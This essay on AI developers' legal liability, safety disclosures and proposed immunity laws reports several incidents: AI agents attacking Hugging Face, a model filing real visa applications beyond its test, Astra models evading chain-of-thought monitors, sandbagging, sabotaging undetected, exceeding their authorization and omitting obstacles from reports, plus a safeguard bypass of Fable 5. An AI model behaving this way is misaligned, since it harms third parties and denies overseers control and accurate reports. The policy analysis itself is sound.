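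- In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman sued over a man who had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her. Her claims include design defect, failure to warn and negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to a person who is likely to misuse it. In April a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).
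- Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. Her estate sued in state court and his in federal court. Judge Richard Seeborg let both suits continue, because whether ChatGPT encouraged harm to others is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged self-harm. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) quotes the ruling, which did not deal with warnings.
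- In suits over a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI argued in November that it should not have the duty psychotherapists have to tell the authorities about credible threats, as Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*.

The Canadian cases concern a warning to the police about one particular user. A statement in a system card that some people may use the model to plan violence could not replace that warning, but it would help show that OpenAI knew such users existed.

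### Disclosures as evidence against the developer

Claimants already use what developers publish about their own systems. The broadest example is Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), in which four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court on 12 November for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They describe the July escape of OpenAI's agents and similar incidents, then summarize the companies' own warnings and say that the companies are "not wrong". They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at roughly 25%, and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They also quote a passage about harm too large for the insurance industry to cover from Anthropic's prospectus, which the company had filed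 in amended form two days earlier.

A disclosure that Anthropic wrote to protect itself from investors appeared in a complaint by other people within two days. The complaint's claims are still unproven, and a judge may find that general remarks about AI prove little about any one product. Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon", for example, does not identify a defect. A test result for a particular model would be more useful to the nonprofits because it would show what the developer had measured and when.

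In suits by individual users, claimants rely on narrower documents, such as OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, which help to show what the company intended. Orlins reports in *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times* that a February 2025 update removed self-harm from the list of content that ChatGPT must not engage with. The Raines combine this with evidence of what OpenAI could detect. They say its internal monitoring flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence.

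The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, also cite OpenAI's published rules. They allege that ChatGPT helped their daughter stop taking her seizure medicine before she died in February 2026. According to Realtid's Swedish report *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (2026), they point out that the rules make refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a fixed limit, but make refusing to give medical advice only a default that a user can talk the model out of. If OpenAI had kept the rules secret, her parents would have needed discovery to make that comparison.

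California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. The Lithuanian report *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme* (TV3.lt) says he accuses the company of knowingly testing a dangerous product without supervision and of misleading the public. A company spokesman replied that OpenAI had dealt with the problem thoroughly and transparently, and that all the leading AI laboratories face it. Openness after an attack may reduce the penalty or improve the company's reputation, but it does not rebut the charge that the testing was unsafe. OpenAI also cannot use its terms of use against Bonta, because he is enforcing state law.

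### Can an admission raise the standard of care?

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that a developer's public statements can help a court decide what reasonable care requires. In US law, reasonable care can require more than a company's competitors do. Their example is a 1932 case in which a court held a tugboat owner responsible for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio receiver. Few tugs had one, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. The argument then goes like this:

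1. Courts can treat a voluntary standard as evidence of reasonable practice. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body, has published such a standard for managing AI risks.
2. NIST's guidance for generative AI suggests that a developer have a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk.
3. Frontier developers have said in public that their systems could cause catastrophes, and in 2023 several made safety commitments to the White House that mention NIST's framework.
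4. These developers can therefore hardly say that they were unaware of the danger, or that the standard was meant for somebody else. If they had no plan to halt, they may have breached their duty of care.

The argument's first step is sound, and it weakens OpenAI's point that every laboratory has the same problem, which resembles the tugboat owner's excuse. Kierans and colleagues conclude that a company would be liable for any damage caused by its failure to make such a plan. Causation may be hard to prove, because a claimant would have to show that the plan would have prevented the injury. The commitments are also less specific than the argument requires, since they name NIST's framework only as an example of a place where companies can develop and share standards. NIST tells users to apply the framework as best suits them. The evidence that many developers lacked plans to halt dates from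 2024. No court appears to have applied this argument to a frontier developer.

Learned Hand, the judge who decided the tugboat case, later turned its reasoning into a formula. A company is negligent if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, times the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*.

If a precaution only reduces the probability of harm, *P* is the reduction. In an invented example, a developer's published tests imply a 1% chance that its agents will break into another company's network and cause $500 million in damage. A $2 million monitoring system would halve that chance. The system is then worth 0.005 × $500 million = $2.5 million, so the developer is negligent if it does without it. If the tests had implied a 0.5% chance, the system would be worth only $1.25 million and the developer could reasonably leave it out. By publishing the probability,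 the developer has given the claimant the number in the calculation that is hardest to find. A vague warning such as "Our models may behave unexpectedly" would not have provided it.

### Would a developer be safer saying less?

If a company leaves a danger out of its system card, claimants can still use discovery to demand the test results, messages and monitoring logs that reveal it, as they did with the tobacco companies' records. California also holds a company responsible for dangers that it reasonably should have known about, so a developer gains little by claiming it didn't know about a problem that a normal test would have revealed.

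Companies can also be sued for staying silent about a known danger. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes that courts have awarded punitive damages against companies that knew of a danger to users and failed to warn them. In a suit against Google over its Gemini chatbot, the parents of a 13-year-old girl allege that executives knew a new model was Google's most dangerous yet. Their claims include fraudulent concealment, design defect and failure to warn, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'*. Publishing what its executives allegedly knew would have made the concealment claim against Google much harder to make, but the design claim easier.

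Kierans and colleagues believe that openness lowers the legal risk for responsible developers. Their best evidence comes from nuclear energy, where researchers who consulted judges, lawyers and insurers found that good records of safety management can reduce a company's liability. Cason's ruling partly supports this view, because she counted OpenAI's warnings as part of the care it took. In both examples, the company could also show that it had worked to reduce the danger.

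Whether disclosure helps therefore depends largely on what the developer does next. A published report of a failure is evidence of reasonable care if the developer fixes the failure before release, but if the developer promises a fix and releases the model without one, claimants can use the report to show that it knew about the failure and broke its promise. In that case, publishing nothing would have left the developer better off in court if no one had sued for the internal results, but relying on that is risky for a company facing 33 coordinated lawsuits.

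A cautious lawyer would probably advise a developer to keep publishing system cards, but to describe solved problems in detail and unsolved ones in broad terms. Capability scores would stay, because they also advertise the model. Failure rates for unsolved problems would move to internal reports, and firm promises such as "a person will review every change" would become "we use a range of safeguards". Nobody appears to have measured whether lawyers have changed system cards in this way.

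Not running a test is the more harmful way to disclose less. A result that does not exist cannot come up in discovery, and a claimant will find it hard to prove what the missing test would have found. Developers have other reasons to test, because they need to know whether a model works, and customers and governments want the results. But a test that only measures how a model might hurt bystanders has little commercial value, and it produces the evidence an injured bystander would need.

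## Have lawmakers offered AI developers immunity for publishing safety reports?

Lawmakers could change the cautious lawyer's advice by giving developers who publish their test results immunity from liability for certain harms. A US senator proposed this for professional uses of AI in 2025, and an Illinois state senator proposed it for catastrophes in 2026. Neither bill appears to have become law. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require similar reports without offering immunity from injury claims.

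### Immunity for errors in professional work

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the federal bill, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), in June 2025. The RISE Act would make a developer immune from civil liability for errors its product makes while a doctor, lawyer, engineer or other licensed professional is using it to serve a client. The bill's definition of error includes false or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could have foreseen would cause harm, so the immunity would cover many cases of ordinary carelessness.

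To qualify, a developer would have to:

- publish a model card before release, covering the product's training data, tests, intended uses, limitations and safeguards;
- publish the model specification, meaning the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including any hidden prompt;
- tell professionals clearly about known limitations, the ways the product fails and the uses it suits.

The developer could black out only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to give a written reason for each deletion. The standard for the model card is looser. The card would have to follow industry standards and be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers", so if every developer published less rigorous cards, a weak one would still qualify. Technical experts have not agreed on a better standard. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports no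 consensus on the state of the art in modeling AI risks, or on what best practice should involve.

The bill would give developers no immunity for recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation. Its immunity also would not apply when people use a chatbot on their own, so it would not protect OpenAI in the Raines' lawsuit.

A developer would have 30 days to update its documents after it releases a new version or discovers a serious new way the product fails. Suppose it learns on 1 March that its medical assistant sometimes misses a dangerous combination of drugs, and it publishes nothing. If a patient falls ill on 20 March, the developer keeps its immunity, because the deadline is 31 March. If the patient falls ill on 10 April, it loses the immunity, but only if the missing update caused the harm. So the developer could keep its immunity if the patient's doctor admitted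 never reading the documents, much as a similar admission by Karen Bartlett's doctor defeated her failure-to-warn claim against Mutual. The 30-day rule only requires the developer to describe the flaw, not to fix it, though leaving a known danger in place for long might count as reckless.

In her office's press release *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Senator Cynthia Lummis argued that developers face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differing state rules discourage investment. She also said the bill "requires" developers to disclose their specifications, but publication is only a condition of immunity, so a developer that did not want immunity could publish nothing.

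Her reasoning resembles the learned intermediary doctrine for prescription drugs. An injured patient could still sue a careless doctor, but might have nobody to sue if the doctor checked the AI's output as carefully as the profession expects and still missed the error.

### What Illinois SB 3444 would have covered

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would protect the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms". State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed it in February 2026. A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train or had a computing cost above $100 million.

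A critical harm must kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. It must also happen either because somebody creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or because the model acts without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

The developer would be immune if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published two documents. The first is a safety and security protocol, which describes how the developer tests for critical harms and guards against them. The developer must have followed this protocol before releasing the model, but its immunity does not depend on following it afterwards. The second is a transparency report, published at release, which summarizes the test results and what the developer did about any risks it found.

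These documents could be vague. The protocol would need only a "high-level summary" of its main topics and an "illustrative summary" of what the developer "may" do if a model crosses a danger threshold. A developer could redact trade secrets and other proprietary information without giving a reason, and nobody would audit the result. The developer would not have to publish either document for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference from one it had already evaluated.

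Some developers would not have needed to write anything new. A company with a similar protocol could have qualified by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety rules for general-purpose models, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the EU's code of practice in 2025. Complying with another state's similar framework would also have counted, so a developer that already published reports because California required them could have gained immunity in Illinois with the same documents.

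### A negligent disaster under the bill

Suppose a developer spends $300 million on computing to train a model that carries out tasks by itself. A shipping company uses it to plan deliveries. While looking for data on road closures, the model breaks into a water utility's network and disables the equipment that disinfects the water. The water makes 140 people seriously ill.

The developer had tested whether the model would break into other networks, but a programming error recorded some break-ins as normal behavior. A competent review would have found the error, and nobody at the company carried one out. A court applying SB 3444 would go through these steps:

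1. Was this a frontier model? Yes, because its computing cost exceeded $100 million.
2. Was it a critical harm? Yes. More than 100 people suffered serious injuries, the model acted alone, and a person who broke into the network would have committed a crime.
3. Did the developer cause the harm intentionally or recklessly? Probably not. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and nobody at the company knew that the test was broken.
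4. Had the developer published its protocol and followed it before release? Yes, if running the promised test was enough. The victims' best argument is that running a broken test is not following the protocol.
5. Had it published a transparency report? Yes. The report called the risk of break-ins low, which was wrong, but the bill does not withdraw immunity for an honest mistake.

If the court accepted the developer's answer to the fourth question, the victims could recover nothing from the developer. They could still sue the shipping company or the utility, since the bill protects only developers. Without the bill, they would also have a reasonable negligence claim against the developer. The people who drank the water had never seen the transparency report, so its publication gave them no chance to protect themselves.

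If the water had made only 99 people seriously ill and done less than $1 billion of property damage, there would have been no critical harm and all the victims could have sued, so the developer would pay for the smaller disaster but not the larger one. The outcome would also change if an engineer had reported the broken test and a manager had released the model anyway, because that looks reckless. The victims would need the company's internal messages to prove recklessness, so even a developer with a good claim to immunity might have to go through discovery.

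The bill would also have made it cheaper for a developer not to look for problems. If reviewing the test would have cost $500,000 and lowered the chance of a $400 million disaster by one percentage point, the review was worth 0.01 × $400 million = $4 million, and a company that skipped it was negligent under Learned Hand's formula. With immunity for negligence, the company saves $500,000 by skipping the review, and the victims bear the $4 million in expected losses. A review could even hurt the company, because once it knows about the error, it has to fix it or risk being found reckless.

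### OpenAI and Anthropic take sides

Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI testified in favor of SB 3444 in April 2026. According to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026), she argued for a federal framework and against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements." Jamie Radice, a company spokesperson, said OpenAI supported "approaches like this" because they reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

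Anthropic opposed the bill. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state government relations, as saying that transparency laws should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The bill's immunity did not cover all liability, since it excluded smaller harms and reckless conduct, but his objection holds for the negligent disaster described above.

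Legal scholars mostly criticized the requirement of intent or recklessness. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind typically doesn't matter when it engages in highly dangerous activities. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with lawmakers on bills to increase developers' liability, said the companies would get near-total protection in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

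The immunity already seemed unlikely to pass before OpenAI changed its position. Cunningham himself wrote in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI Project said that 90% of Illinois residents in his group's poll opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The poll probably overstates informed opposition, because an advocacy group commissioned it and the question, as Wisor described it, did not mention the conditions for immunity.

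In May, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that OpenAI did "not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduces the statement from the newsletter Transformer. Niedermeyer said OpenAI had backed the bill as a step toward consistent national standards and had been "silent" on the immunity, which some people took as an endorsement.

The April statements that reporters quoted fit this account, since they do not mention immunity. But it is hard to separate support for SB 3444 from support for immunity, its main provision. The bill requires a developer to publish the protocol and the report only if it wants immunity, so without that provision almost nothing would be left of the bill.

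On 22 May the Illinois Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments committee. The Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026), lists no vote on the bill.

### Reports without immunity

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed a different Illinois bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. It requires the largest AI companies to write and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks, and to let outside auditors check whether they do. Miller reports that New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, originally required audits too, but that legislators removed the requirement after the industry objected.

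SB 315 also has a provision that lawyers call a "safe harbor," but it is much more modest than the one in SB 3444. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a developer can satisfy the law by complying with a designated equivalent, as it can in California and New York. This saves the company from doing the same paperwork twice but does not block anyone's injury claim.

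Illinois's SB 315 gives individuals no new right to sue, but it doesn't take away the rights they already have. The Legal Examiner headline *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* could suggest that it does. The water victims could not sue a developer for breaking SB 315 itself, but they could bring an ordinary negligence claim and try to use a bad audit as evidence.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. A large developer must also tell the truth about whether it follows its own safety framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The ban does not apply to good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances.

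Under that rule, the developer in the water example might owe a penalty for calling the risk low. It believed its own report, but a judge could decide that relying on an unreviewed test was unreasonable. Either way, the victims could still sue over the illness, because the good-faith exception would protect only the statement. The exception works like the SEC's 1979 rule for forecasts.

Another California law, AB 316, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense in a civil suit that the system acted autonomously, according to *New Laws 2026*, a digest of the state's legislation. SB 3444 would have done nearly the reverse in Illinois, because one of its two routes to immunity applied only if the model acted without meaningful human intervention.

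### What happened to the immunity in California's SB 813

California legislators also considered giving developers immunity if an outside body certified their systems. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the March 2025 version of the bill. The attorney general would designate private organizations to certify AI models and applications, and developers would receive civil immunity for harms caused by certified systems. Pillsbury called this a "certification shield" and described it as an affirmative defense against certain claims, which the developer has to raise and prove.

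Lawmakers appear to have removed the immunity before Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. By then the bill focused on choosing qualified auditors. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813* defines an "independent verification organization" as an AI auditor that a state agency has designated for its expertise. Its audits would check whether a system complies with state law or meets an advanced safety standard. The announcement from the office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, also describes the law as a framework for independent assessments.

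The law's place in California's statutes supports the same conclusion. As GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows, the law adds a chapter only to the Government Code, whereas AB 316, which does change what a defendant can argue, amended the Civil Code.

Even without formal immunity, a developer that passed a demanding audit could still offer the result in court as evidence of reasonable care. The claimant could respond that the auditor checked the wrong things. If the developer had failed the audit, the result would help the claimant instead.

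### Limits on what a disclaimer can do

Some legislators want to make it easier to sue AI developers and harder for developers to disclaim liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers for defective design and failure to warn, among other grounds. It would also restrict contract terms that limit a developer's liability. In Illinois, state Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced a similar bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), one day after Cunningham filed SB 3444.

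Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 is broader. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) explains that the draft would allow claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, including for psychological anguish. Claimants would not have to show that a safer design existed if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable.

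A rule like this would probably defeat the clause in OpenAI's terms under which people use ChatGPT at their "sole risk". It would have less effect on a notice that ChatGPT makes mistakes, because such a notice doesn't take away anyone's rights. The notice could still help OpenAI, as it did against Walters.

The EU's revised product liability directive, which is already law, goes further than these proposals. Neither a contract nor national law can limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability to an injured person under the directive, so an EU country could not pass its own version of SB 3444 for these claims. The directive protects only natural persons, so a company that loses money because of faulty AI has to rely on other law.

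European courts also presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer refuses a court order to disclose relevant evidence, until the manufacturer proves otherwise. A developer that keeps a bad test result secret therefore takes a bigger risk in Europe, provided the claimant can persuade the court to order disclosure.

### The case for protecting companies that speak up

Supporters of a safe harbor argue, plausibly, that limited protection from lawsuits could prevent more harm than the lawsuits it blocks would have. When fear of being sued keeps a company quiet about its failures, other developers repeat the same mistakes, and governments learn of a danger only after someone has been hurt.

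At a White House meeting in November 2026, officials from Donald Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a White House group on AI policy, urged government agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones. They thought the agencies' existing criteria for taking action might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing information. This account comes from an unnamed official whose interview with Bloomberg was relayed by the Egyptian outlet Shorouk News in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*.

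A month earlier, the same group had told developers to report and fix incidents or face unspecified consequences. Its head, Jay Clayton, said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). The two positions are compatible if the agencies withhold only their own penalties. An agency cannot normally cancel a victim's claim under state law.

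Nobody appears to have measured how much fear of lawsuits discourages AI developers from issuing warnings. Some companies report embarrassing incidents without a promise of immunity. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes how an Anthropic model being tested could not load a practice form, found the real one on a State Department website and submitted it. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August, and Anthropic itself told the government about them. One disclosure doesn't show that companies usually report such incidents, because outsiders cannot count the ones that companies did not disclose.

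Immunity would also remove more pressure on developers in the United States than in a country with strict AI regulation. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules. Experts cited in the article doubt that current US law covers AI agents that act on their own. If the country relies mainly on lawsuits, a bill that blocks them for the worst disasters would leave few other safeguards. Congress may still choose regulation. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

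### Protecting the report but not the harm

Lawmakers can reduce the legal risk of being candid about hazards without barring injury claims, as Congress did for dangerous roads. States that want federal money for road safety have to identify their hazardous locations, and they worried that injured drivers would use those lists in court. Federal law therefore keeps material that officials compile for this purpose out of discovery and evidence.

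The Supreme Court upheld that rule in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), which concerned a fatal crash at an intersection that the Washington State county had already sought money to improve. The victim's family could still sue the county and get accident reports that the police had compiled for their own purposes.

A similar rule for AI could keep a developer's incident report out of court but leave its test logs and internal messages open to discovery. The water victims could then prove their case from the faulty test itself, though this would be harder, because a clear report by the company's own engineers is easier to use than thousands of log files. The rule should also bind both sides. Otherwise, the developer would have another liability shield, because it could show the jury its report to prove that it had been careful, while the victims could not quote the same report to prove what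 the developer knew.

| Design | What the developer gains | Can victims still sue it for negligence? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity for publishing (SB 3444) | No liability for covered disasters | No | Careless testing becomes cheaper |
| Immunity for certification (SB 813 as first proposed) | A defense for certified systems | Not if the defense applies | Certifiers may win clients by being lenient |
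| Report kept out of court | Victims cannot quote the report | Yes, with other evidence | Negligence is harder to prove |
| Good-faith exception (SB 53) | No penalty for an honest and reasonable misstatement | Yes | Victims can still quote the report |
| Limited penalties for reported incidents | Less to fear from regulators | Yes | Regulators give up a sanction |

Keeping reports out of court makes most sense for confidential reports to the government, which needs details that a company would never publish. The case is weaker for system cards, because developers already publish them without that protection. If courts could not consider system cards, a developer would also have less to lose by making promises in them that it didn't intend to keep.

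Insurance could also reward candor. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, quoted by PPC Land, suggested requiring AI companies to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to work out how large the risks are. A developer with good test results could show them to its insurer and ask for a lower premium, and victims would keep their claims. US nuclear companies already fund shared insurance pools, which paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Weil objects that nuclear plants must also follow detailed safety rules that experts broadly agree on, and that experts have no such agreement about AI. Pools for AI would also have to be very large if Anthropic is right that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

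## Has admitting risk reduced the pressure on AI developers to act?

Safety reports may help an AI developer outside court even if they give it no legal immunity. Regulators, customers and the public might demand less of a company that has already told them about a danger. Testing this requires estimating what they would have demanded if the company had said less about the same risk. If they would have demanded more, the admission reduced the pressure to act.

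A developer gains most from admitting a problem that outsiders would soon discover anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outsiders put 4 units of pressure on a developer that admits a problem and 10 on one they catch hiding it. If the chance of getting caught is 20%, hiding the problem brings an expected 0.2 × 10 = 2 units, so admitting it doubles the pressure. If the chance is 60%, hiding it brings an expected 6 units, so admitting it lowers the pressure by a third.

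The hypothesis would gain support if an official cited a company's openness as a reason to leave it alone, or if a similar problem drew a stronger response when an outsider revealed it. It would lose support if outsiders used an admission to make new demands. If a developer kept admitting a worsening problem and nobody made it stop, that would also fit the hypothesis, but it could have other causes.

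### Five admissions in 2026

| Admission | Developer's next step | Response of outsiders | By early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| June: Anthropic's Mythos 5, without safeguards, could help capable attackers with chemical or biological weapons | Gave it to selected partners and sold a version with more safeguards | Export controls three days later, over a different problem | Anthropic has released successors in the same two versions |
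| August: OpenAI "cannot rule out" critical cyber capability in Astra | Paused some work, then restricted advanced cyber use at release | No official demand specific to this admission is apparent | GPT-6.2 Astra has tighter default limits |
| September: Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor | Released it the same day, with extra monitoring | Safety researchers objected | GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitors better in some tests |
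| September: GPT-6.1 Astra was not good enough at staying within its authority | Canceled the release | Press coverage, but no order from a regulator | OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra instead |
| October: Anthropic's models had misused government systems | Reported the incidents and said they had ended | The White House told all developers to report incidents | No penalties for failing to report are apparent |

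### The warning about Mythos 5

Anthropic judged in its June system card that Mythos 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for helping people make novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It released the model on 9 June in two forms. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

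On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

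The government acted on a weakness that an outsider had found and Anthropic considered minor, rather than on the graver warning that Anthropic had published itself. The hypothesis that admitting risk reduces pressure to act predicts this. But officials had other reasons to treat the two differently, because anyone could buy Fable 5, while only selected partners could use Mythos 5. Politics may also have played a part, since Anthropic had clashed with the Pentagon earlier in the year. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

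The warning did not lead Anthropic to change how it released such models. On 1 September it published the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which again share one underlying model but have two different levels of safeguards.

### Astra's ability to attack computers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets danger thresholds for its models. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached this level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

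According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required the slowdown. Admitting the risk therefore triggered a delay that OpenAI had accepted in advance. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described further delays, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) for the latest models the company meant to release. It estimated that the new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored.

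OpenAI evidently did not treat its admission of risk as a substitute for precautions. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Two days later the company released the model, at first reserving advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers. When it launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, it tightened the default limits further. In an internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, the new model ran arbitrary code in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded the limits obstruct some legitimate security research and make the new model less useful than its predecessor for permitted security work.

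### Reasoning that monitors can miss

Advanced models often write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. Developers run automated monitors over this text to catch misconduct early. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra was released, reported that the model had more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

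OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because it had seen the evasion mostly when it told the model to evade, and because Astra broke fewer security rules than Sol overall. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into off-limits systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere, and a less readable chain of thought makes this harder to check.

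Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) noted that Astra seemed to write out less of its reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking its design further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard, though no regulator appears to have asked for one.

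In November OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitors in some tests and showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi gave the company "kudos" for admitting that the model had also reached OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement. The admission did not stop him from criticizing the company. He doubted that the safeguards would be enough when they mattered most, and he saw no plan to fix the monitoring problem.

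Among OpenAI's cases, this one fits the hypothesis best, since the company admitted a problem, released the model, and ten weeks later admitted that the problem had grown. But outsiders could not easily have measured the evasion themselves, so they would probably have demanded less if OpenAI had kept quiet. A more likely reason for the lack of pressure is that the safety overview set no minimum level of monitorability for releasing a model, although OpenAI's framework did set a comparable threshold for cyberattacks.

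### The release OpenAI canceled

In late September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the model had faults in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it described its work to users. OpenAI also briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed after cutting off their internet access.

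This case counts against the idea that companies admit risks instead of acting on them, because OpenAI gave up a release of its flagship model. But the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, omits known obstacles from reports on its work more often than GPT-6 Astra does, and this fault is close to one of those that stopped GPT-6.1's release. OpenAI says it is investigating the cause. Without the same measurement for GPT-6.1, outsiders cannot tell whether the company improved the model enough or accepted a lower standard.

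### When Anthropic dropped a promise and added a report

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, was published in 2023 and committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports on the dangers of its models and Frontier Safety Roadmaps on its plans for dealing with them. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

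Suppose Anthropic trains a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and its safeguards are not ready. Under the old policy, the company had to stop until they were. Under the new one, it describes the danger in a Risk Report and may continue if a competitor is close behind. The public learns more about the danger than before, but can no longer hold the company to a promise to stop.

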